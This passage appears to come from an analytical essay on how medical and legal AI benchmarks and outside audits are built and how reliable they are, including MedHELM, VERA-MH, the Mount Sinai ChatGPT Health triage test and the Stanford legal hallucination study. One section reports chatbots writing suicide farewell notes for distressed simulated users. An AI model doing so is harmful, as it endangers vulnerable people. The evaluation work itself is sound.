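About a third of MedHELM's benchmarks require free-text answers, such as a clinical note. A jury of three language models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's instructions vary between benchmarks but are the same for every item within a benchmark.

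General criteria save physicians a great deal of work, but they leave more to the grader. A grader given only the word "completeness" has to work out for itself that the head injury matters most in the message from the man on warfarin, whereas a rubric written for that message specifies this. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric for each item, which HealthBench already has, could work better.

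Answer keys can be wrong too. In one MedHELM benchmark, some reference answers contained facts from the patient's record that the tested models had never received. The researchers used a language model to flag these cases and found that removing them did not change the models' ranking.

Errors in other fields have had much larger effects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports on an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty and graduate researchers. Most of the supposedly wrong answers they examined were due to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another.

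The corrected scores leave out questions that the experts could not repair, so the scores before and after correction do not cover exactly the same questions. An audit can also inflate a model's score if reviewers check the answers marked wrong more closely than those marked right. Even so, errors of this size are troubling in a subject where experts can check an answer by working through the problem, which is often easier than settling what a doctor should tell a patient.

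VERA-MH has a more detailed rubric, with five dimensions. Graders judge whether the chatbot:

- notices signs of suicide risk;
- asks directly about suicidal thoughts when it should;
- guides the person towards human help;
- keeps the conversation supportive;
- is open about the limits of AI and avoids encouraging harm.

They rate each dimension as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm, with a fourth option for conversations with no sign of risk. The worst behaviour in the conversation determines the rating. A chatbot that is warm and attentive for 20 messages but never mentions a crisis line to someone who needs one receives the lowest rating for guidance to human help.

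This rule is sensible for a safety test, but it can put two clinicians who disagree about a single detail at opposite ends of the scale. Bentley and colleagues warn that this could weaken the test's construct validity.

### Measuring agreement between clinicians

If clinicians cannot agree on which answers are good, a score based on their judgement means little. Simple percentages of agreement exaggerate the consensus, because people who chose ratings at random would sometimes match. Bentley and colleagues therefore used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

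α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

The published figures are detailed enough to reproduce the result. Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations on the five dimensions. That makes 450 sets of three ratings, and 1,350 pairs of ratings to compare. The two clinicians in a pair disagreed 229 times, or in 16.96% of pairs. Across all their ratings, they chose the four options 33.6%, 30.7%, 23.9% and 11.9% of the time. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would disagree in about 72.21% of pairs. So

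α = 1 − 0.1696 / 0.7221 ≈ 0.765,

which Bentley and colleagues report as 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

This is a good result for a difficult subject, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained on the rubric beforehand, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians from elsewhere might well agree less. When the six disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of the disagreements.

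Clinicians agreed much less about MedHELM's free-text answers. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the benchmarks, and their intraclass correlation was 0.43. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It is not directly comparable with Krippendorff's alpha, but 0.43 is low. Clinicians can easily disagree about what makes an answer complete, and the narrower questions in VERA-MH's rubric leave less room for this. Belli and colleagues found that turning the rubric into a flowchart of mostly yes-or-no questions made ratings more consistent.

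A team can add detail to a rubric until every rater gives the same score, but that score could still measure the wrong thing. For example, clinicians could agree perfectly on whether a chatbot mentioned a crisis line without knowing whether anyone would call it.

### Checking the model grader

MedHELM's jury of language models had a correlation of 0.47 with the clinicians' ratings, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can take over grading from scarce and expensive clinicians. But BERTScore, an older automatic method that measures how similar an answer's wording and meaning are to a reference answer, reached 0.44. With only 56 answers, such a small difference is weak evidence that the jury understands medicine better. The team also got similar results with other combinations of three graders, which suggests the grading is consistent but would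 not reveal a mistake that all the graders share.

The evidence for VERA-MH is stronger. Bentley and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the majority view of the three clinicians and got an alpha of 0.81. Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority vote removes some individual errors, which may explain why GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority view more than they agreed with one another. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as a fourth rater, the alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

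In a safety test, the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. When most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the model graders gave the same rating only 77.4% to 84.9% of the time, depending on the grader. They therefore missed roughly one in five of the most serious failures, which is not obvious from an overall alpha of about 0.8. A company could get a somewhat better safety score from these graders than from clinicians, although the graders also made errors in the other direction.

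Agreement also depended on which chatbot the grader was judging. GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.92 with the clinicians on conversations with GPT-4o, but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Longer and more complicated replies seem to be harder for everyone to rate. Favouritism by GPT-4o towards its own style is probably not the main reason for the gap, because graders from other companies showed a similar pattern and the clinicians themselves were most consistent on GPT-4o's conversations. Each group had only 30 conversations, but the difference suggests that benchmark writers need to recheck their graders as chatbots change.

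They also need to do so when the benchmark changes. Belli and colleagues cite these agreement figures to support the newer VERA-MH, which has ten times as many profiles. Bentley and colleagues caution that their results apply to the earlier version.

### When people use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows why the final check matters. The study, led from the University of Oxford, measured how well three models handled ten medical scenarios alone and how well members of the public handled them with the models' help.

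Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website. Participants usually worked through two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

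When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

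The transcripts show where information got lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and people were not good at picking the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

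Neither of two cheaper tests predicted these failures. The researchers found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also had language models play the patients in place of the participants. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario had no clear relationship with people's results.

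The same problem could affect VERA-MH, which also depends on simulated users. It may be smaller because VERA-MH scores what the chatbot writes rather than what the user concludes. But Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether its results carry over to real conversations.

The Oxford study has limits. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, although their exam scores alone cannot show that. The participants were also only imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly.

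### Unstated assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that such gaps come from assumptions that benchmark writers leave unstated. They divide these into task assumptions, which concern the conversation (for instance, that a patient will describe every symptom in one clear message), and outcome assumptions, which concern what happens afterwards (for instance, that the patient will follow the advice). Benchmark writers can correct task assumptions by using more realistic conversations, but testing outcome assumptions requires a study of people's behaviour.

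They express the gap between performance in use, R_D, and performance on the benchmark, R_B, as a sum of the effects Γ of the individual assumptions:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ

They then apply this to the Oxford data by dropping one assumption at a time.

| Who wrote the messages and gave the answer | Correct condition | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrote the scenario; the model answered alone | 95% | – |
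| Members of the public wrote a single message; the model answered | 83% | 12 |
| Members of the public had a full conversation; the model answered | 64% | 19 |
| Members of the public gave the final answer themselves | 34% | 30 |

By this estimate, a better benchmark could account for 31 of the 61 points, but detecting the other 30 would require human participants. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, a shorter summary by Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis in a patient who ignores the advice.

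The precise split deserves little weight because it comes from one study of three old models, and dropping the assumptions in a different order would change the 12 and the 19. Raman and colleagues also describe the experiment as deployment with real patients, but the participants were volunteers reading invented scenarios. Some of the final 30 points may reflect how the models wrote. If a model lists several mostly wrong conditions, a reader's failure to choose the right one is partly due to the model's answer. A benchmark could reward clearer answers, though researchers would still need human participants to test whether this helped.

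The underlying distinction is still useful, and other research supports it. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers preferred notes they had written with the help of a language model, but the model did not make them better at deciding which patients needed tests for conditions such as malaria. A benchmark based on the workers' opinions would have shown an improvement even though care for the patients had not improved.

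Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark writers publish a "BenchmarkCard", a short form stating who wrote the items, whether they contain complete information and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then compare the answers with its own plans, test the assumptions about conversations first with a small sample of real messages, and run a trial only for the most important assumptions about behaviour. This should cost less than a trial of every product, but nobody has yet shown that the cards change what hospitals do.

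### Ranking models instead of grading them

A benchmark with misleading scores might still put models in the right order. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings of models hold up surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even when the scores themselves do not. He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but possible to fix, according to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, *Quanta Magazine*'s October 2026 interview with him about his new book on benchmarks.

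Hardt's evidence comes largely from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data and made it as different as possible from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images, except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is impressive, but it shows which designs learn best from new data, and a hospital buys a finished chatbot and does not retrain it. Hardt also acknowledges that benchmark results transfer poorly to the real world for many reasons.

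The Oxford results give the idea little support in medicine. Working alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often, followed by GPT-4o and then Command R+. In conversations with people, Command R+ came first and GPT-4o last. In the participants' final answers, GPT-4o's users listed the highest number of relevant conditions on average, and Command R+'s users listed the lowest. A buyer could not have relied on the ranking of the models working alone to predict the other two rankings, though some of the differences are within the margin of error and three models are too few to settle the matter.

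The models tested in MedHELM differed much more in win rate than in average score. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each won 66% of their head-to-head comparisons, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro won 23%, but all nine models had average scores between 0.68 and 0.77. The order of the models also depends on the measure used. GPT-4o had a slightly higher average score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.74 against 0.73) but a lower win rate (58% against 63%). All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are of little use for choosing a model today.

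Comparing scores between MedHELM's categories is even riskier. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models are weakest at administration and much better at writing notes. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, because a jury of language models graded all the note-writing benchmarks, while the administrative ones had fixed correct answers. A jury that gives most competent answers four out of five will produce high scores, whereas a billing code is marked either right or wrong.

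Even a perfect ranking would not be enough in a high-stakes field. A hospital could use it to find the safest of nine chatbots, but would still need to know whether that one is safe enough to use.

### Who has to agree

Adam Rodman, the Boston physician who called for outside benchmarks, wanted ones that all sides agree are meaningful, but the experts who judge models' answers have usually been a small, similar group. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers to health questions. Panels generally had five or fewer members, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and the studies defined terms such as accuracy differently.

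Clinicians are the right people to decide whether advice is medically safe. The Oxford participants' trouble choosing between several diagnoses suggests that clinicians are less well placed to judge whether a patient will understand it. The staff who schedule appointments and send bills know which administrative errors cause trouble, but MedHELM's survey included only clinicians.

How experts reach agreement also affects the test. The Oxford doctors revised each scenario until all three gave the same answer, which makes the answer key trustworthy but removes the ambiguous cases that doctors regularly face. Bentley and colleagues used a majority vote instead, and one of the three clinicians dissented in a quarter of the ratings. A benchmark could report this disagreement alongside the score to show which failures are clear and which are debatable.

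VERA-MH had the most open procedure of the three. Its developers held a 60-day public consultation and took comments from clinicians, AI developers, advocacy groups, policymakers and people with personal experience of mental health problems or suicidal thoughts. But the team at Spring Health ran the consultation and made the changes, and commenting on a test does not commit a company to accept its results. Belli and colleagues say that experts have not yet settled on best practice for chatbots in this area and that the rubric may have to change, perhaps dramatically.

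There are good reasons to give AI companies a say in a test. They know how their systems work, and they can find real faults in it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But they also have an interest in removing the items their models fail.

A reasonable compromise would be to let companies comment publicly on the rubric and sample items before anyone scores a model, but leave the decisions to people who do not work for them. A company that had the chance to comment would find it harder to dismiss a bad score by blaming the test. If a company later reported a faulty item, reviewers could check a random selection of the items its model had passed as well as those it had failed.

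## What outside tests found after companies had made their claims

Researchers at hospitals, universities and a non-profit have tested AI products that companies had already released and described as accurate or safe. The companies replied publicly to four of these tests, three in health and one in law.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and ask about their health. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company called it "support that people can trust" but said it did not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. But OpenAI also said that physicians had helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, and that it had evaluated the underlying model with its own benchmark, HealthBench.

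Two days later, a team led from the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing how the product triaged patients, or sorted them by how urgently they needed care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care.

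ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had independently chosen the correct levels using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, such as the two most urgent for suspected appendicitis.

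Among the vignettes with a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of its responses about patients who could have stayed at home. It was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within 48 hours.

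The 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). When a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers also tested four textbook ones.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
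| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The researchers chose the conditions, so neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in ordinary use. They also ran the four textbook cases more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

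In the published peer-review file, the same referee objects that the researchers did not really run 960 separate tests on the product, because changing details such as race and gender had little effect on most answers. The main exception was the comment from friends or family. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, it raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, and slightly more than half of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

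The over-triage figure also covers only a few conditions, including a sore throat and bleeding from haemorrhoids. Without test results, ChatGPT Health sent these patients to a doctor 95% of the time, compared with 34% when it had them. Few people at home have recent test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. But telling someone with rectal bleeding to make an appointment is a much less dangerous mistake than telling someone with a severe asthma attack to wait.

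The researchers also tested whether a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared when patients mentioned suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Ramaswamy and colleagues also concluded that the banner appeared more often when patients had not identified a method of suicide, but the evidence for this is weak, much weaker than the evidence that the banner was unreliable. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 23 of 96 responses without a method and 16 of 96 with one, and all 23 came from a single scenario.

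### OpenAI's reply and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because its design did not match how health conversations in ChatGPT usually develop. The study's prompt did tell ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

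When referees raised a similar objection, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were clear and complete, so real patients would probably get worse results. Lin makes the same connection in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, describing the Oxford trial, in which people using chatbots often left out important details. However, a chatbot may recover some of those details by asking questions, which the Mount Sinai prompt prevented. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary conversations would have produced a higher or lower error rate.

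Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes. They used either the original wording or a message that sounded more like a patient's, and asked for either a letter choice or an ordinary written answer.

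| Wording and type of answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged on the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Letting the models answer in their own words made the emergency results look worse, partly because of the scale. The models often told patients to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency room if, for example, a home ketone test was high. Two AI models converted these answers into letters on the scale and usually scored such advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the only more urgent level was to go immediately. Every under-triaged written answer was of this kind. A physician on the team reviewed two of them and considered both safe.

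Format matters, as OpenAI claimed, but it does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. In the original format, the six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency room every time. ChatGPT Health told the same patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health may have been running on a weaker model, since the Mount Sinai team's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini.

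The case of the asthma patient without test results is more debatable. The six models chose the emergency room in only 4 of 12 attempts, but the reviewing physician doubted that it was the only reasonable answer. The version with test results is more concerning because the patient had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues identify as signs of impending respiratory failure.

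The re-test also has weaknesses. In an earlier experiment with 17 scenarios of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that patient-style messages and written answers improved accuracy by 6.4 points. On their version of the asthma case, three models chose the emergency room in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in every attempt when they could write freely. After the Mount Sinai vignettes gave the opposite result, the researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores performance. They now recommend testing chatbots in conversations, with prepared answers to the questions a model is likely to ask.

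In June 2026, OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in those from older models or other physicians. This evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, not from a repeat of the Mount Sinai test.

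### Specialist medical tools against general models

OpenEvidence gives US doctors free access to a chatbot that draws on the medical literature and carries advertising. The company has announced that its AI was the first to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam. UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors already use. Both products imply that an AI tool built for medicine is better for doctors than a general one.

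Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin compared general models with clinical tools on 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*). For the version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, they switched to newer general models and added 100 questions that clinicians had asked during their work. The table combines the benchmark scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with the physicians' ratings from the peer-review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026).

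| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' questions (rated 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, well below the advertised 100%, although the company may have used different exam questions. The MedQA results are less one-sided than the study's title suggests, because Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but that part of the study drew the most serious objections.

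A referee pointed out that OpenAI had written HealthBench and had also made both GPT-4.1, which graded the answers in the first version, and GPT-5, which scored highest. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This makes favouritism towards one company less likely, but the graders were also the three general models in the test, and they could all prefer the style of a general chatbot. The referee accepted the panel as an improvement and asked the researchers to treat HealthBench as supplementary evidence, which they did.

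The physicians' ratings are better evidence. The researchers used 100 questions that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's own GPT system. Three of 12 physicians, chosen at random, rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written it. Six systems answered every question, which produced 1,800 sets of ratings. All 12 physicians rated the general models higher overall than the two clinical tools.

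These physicians often disagreed about individual answers, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.10 to 0.20, far below the usual minimum of 0.70. Physicians can disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 and still favour the same systems across a hundred questions, so the ratings are reasonable evidence for the overall ranking but poor evidence about any particular answer.

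The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented information, so the ratings do not show that the clinical tools were more dangerous. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84, and UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions. A refusal is unhelpful to a doctor, but it can be the right response when a tool lacks good evidence.

The researchers used physicians but still queried the products unequally. They sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces (APIs), with web search turned on, but typed them into the clinical tools' websites by hand. Hidden instructions or length limits on those websites could have affected the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API, and that the format of an answer is part of what a doctor gets from the product. Using the websites is a fair way to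 test the clinical tools, but a doctor who uses ChatGPT or Gemini through its website may get different answers from those the researchers got.

The researchers also queried the general models later, in February 2026, while at least some of the clinical tools' benchmark answers dated from the previous autumn. Both clinical tools had the same MedQA scores in the two versions of the study, so the researchers probably reused the old answers. They queried the clinical tools again in February for the clinicians' questions, which makes that comparison fairer. But those questions came from NYU's GPT system and could favour the general models, because doctors may ask a general chatbot different things from what they would look up in a specialist tool.

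Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and apologise. The company accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for API access to build a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the study's supervising researchers, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The study's 2025 version lists consulting for Google among Oermann's interests, and Google's Gemini came first on two of the three tests.

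If the researchers wanted to compete with OpenEvidence, that could have influenced which questions they chose, but it would not easily explain why 12 blinded physicians preferred the other systems. If OpenEvidence did refuse API access, it contributed to the unequal querying.

UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample, that others could not reproduce it and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answers. The researchers released the rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. Keeping the questions private keeps them out of models' training data, but it also means UpToDate can't check them.

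A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. None of its authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The preprint is therefore weaker as independent evidence, though it still has some value. One of the *Nature Medicine* referees also mentioned NOHARM, a separate safety benchmark on which a specialist medical model narrowly beat the best general one. General models may well be better for many questions that doctors ask, but it is still unclear whether they are better across medicine.

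### Transluce's simulated conversations

AI companies' claims about mental health are usually vaguer than a claim of a perfect exam score. Anthropic, for example, says it has invested heavily in training and in software that recognises signs of a crisis. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI models behave, tested how well such safeguards work.

In August 2026 Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. AI-simulated users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania over several messages, and it measured 14 kinds of behaviour in the models' replies. According to the Axios article *Study*, newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

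Most models still helped too readily with concerning requests, writing farewell notes or fiction about suicide for users who showed signs of distress. Replies increasingly mixed helpful and harmful material, such as advice to seek support followed by the requested text. Older models more often produced the harmful material without such advice.

Many of these mixed replies would get full marks on a test that checked only whether a chatbot mentioned a crisis line. The Mount Sinai banner count is similarly limited because it does not measure what the chatbot wrote. In the original Mount Sinai vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 1 of 64 responses to psychiatric cases with a single correct triage level, so its advice could be sound even when the banner was missing.

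Transluce made its simulated users more realistic with help from the companies it was testing. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Outsiders could hardly get this information any other way. But a company that searches its own records may overlook a problem or decline to pass it on, and Transluce could not easily tell if this had happened. Working with the companies also raises questions about Transluce's independence.

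Simulated users can write realistic messages and still behave unlike real people over a whole conversation. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients identified a relevant medical condition far more often than real people did. This is less of a problem for Transluce's comparisons of old and new models, which face the same kind of simulated user, than for estimates of how often a model would fail a real person in crisis. Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let others check how much the results depend on the simulation.

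The companies' replies were much friendlier than OpenAI's response to Mount Sinai. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work to do. Anthropic welcomed the information on where its safeguards could improve, and Google said Gemini continued to get better. OpenAI had a sound reason to prefer this study, because conversations of several messages are closer to ordinary use than a single message that demands a letter. The results were also better for OpenAI, which is a less impressive reason to prefer it.

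### Legal research without invented citations

General chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and judges have punished lawyers who cited them in filings. As a remedy, companies that sell legal databases offered AI tools that first retrieve real documents and then base their answers on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its product Lexis+ AI. Its competitor Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database.

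Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Stanford University, tested these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote just over 200 legal questions and registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to change the test after seeing the results. Some questions were ordinary research tasks, while others concerned recent changes in the law or contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims.

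By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, did so on 43%. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly 5 to 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two legal products. Retrieving real documents evidently helped, but both legal products still gave many wrong answers.

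One wrong answer from Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case that established the standard is real, and a link to it would work. LexisNexis could argue that its promise was true because it covered only the linked citations, not the accuracy of the whole answer. The wording supports this reading. But a lawyer who saw "100% hallucination-free" in an advertisement could easily have expected more, and citing a real case that is no longer good law can do as much damage in court as citing an invented one.

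The dispute with Thomson Reuters began before the researchers had tested its main product, AI-Assisted Research. The company had refused their request for access, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered another of its tools, Ask Practical Law AI, which answers from the company's practical guides and was not designed for searching case law. Critics reasonably objected that this was a poor comparison with Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

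Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy, and that it tells customers to check the answers. Both results could be correct if the Stanford questions were harder than those lawyers usually ask. The questions with false premises were meant to be difficult. But outsiders could read the Stanford questions and could not examine the company's test in the same way. Thomson Reuters could have settled much of the argument by publishing a sample of its questions and the graded answers.

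### Comparing the four cases

Outside tests most clearly contradicted claims that were specific or absolute. OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect exam score, but outsiders measured a lower one on similar questions. Thomson Reuters had said that it avoided hallucinations, but a third of the answers from its main research tool contained them. LexisNexis had made a narrower promise, which the Stanford results did not disprove. No experiment could refute OpenAI's phrase "support that people can trust", but ChatGPT Health's handling of the asthma case counts against the company's narrower claim to have worked on how urgently the product tells people to seek care.

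Outside tests also found strengths that the companies could fairly advertise. Transluce confirmed that newer models respond better to people in crisis, and the Stanford team found that tools with a legal database hallucinated less than GPT-4. The Mount Sinai team's results did the most damage to a product's reputation, but they also showed that ChatGPT Health handled every stroke and meningitis case correctly.

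The outside tests were weakest as estimates of how often a product fails. Mount Sinai's emergency figure is based on only two medical conditions, Transluce's users were simulated, and the Stanford researchers deliberately wrote difficult questions. The NYU team used questions from clinicians at work, but only 100, all from one hospital system. A single wrong answer can disprove a promise of perfection, but an error rate that a hospital or law firm could rely on requires a large, representative sample of the questions people ask. The companies hold most of those questions.

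## Why several institutions miss less than one

Test questions that a hospital collects from its own patients and doctors represent only that hospital. When several institutions work together, they get a better estimate of a model's average performance because no single institution dominates the score. They can also cover more kinds of failure because one may test for something the others forgot. These two benefits depend on different assumptions, and a project can achieve one without the other.

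### A better estimate of the average

Suppose J hospitals each contribute n items to a benchmark, and each hospital's score counts equally. Chance affects the average in two ways. A model may do better on some hospitals' cases than on others', and within each hospital it will do better on some items than on others. The variance of the average is

variance = (standard deviation between sites)² / J + (standard deviation between items)² / (J × n)

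A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. The standard error of the final score is the square root of its variance.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 6 points between sites and 45 points between items. The standard deviation between items is about 45 points when each item is marked right or wrong and a model gets 72% of them right.

| Where the items come from | Variance from sites | Variance from items | Standard error (points) |
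|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from one hospital | 36.0 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 from one hospital | 36.0 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 500 from each of two hospitals | 18.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 from each of ten hospitals | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

When a test draws 1,000 items from one hospital, most of its error comes from the choice of hospital, so collecting ten times as many items there barely reduces the error. Drawing 1,000 items from ten hospitals instead cuts the error by more than half.

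A team with 1,000 items from one hospital could easily mistake them for a random sample of all medical cases. It would then calculate a standard error of 45/√1,000, or 1.4 points, when the true figure is 6.2. The team couldn't detect the mistake from its own data, because measuring how much hospitals differ requires data from more than one.

The formula assumes that the hospitals are roughly a random sample of the places where people will use the model. Ten teaching hospitals in Boston would not be such a sample, and their average could be far from a rural clinic's score. Even if the average were exact, a particular hospital's score would typically differ from it by 6 points.

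### The Epic sepsis model

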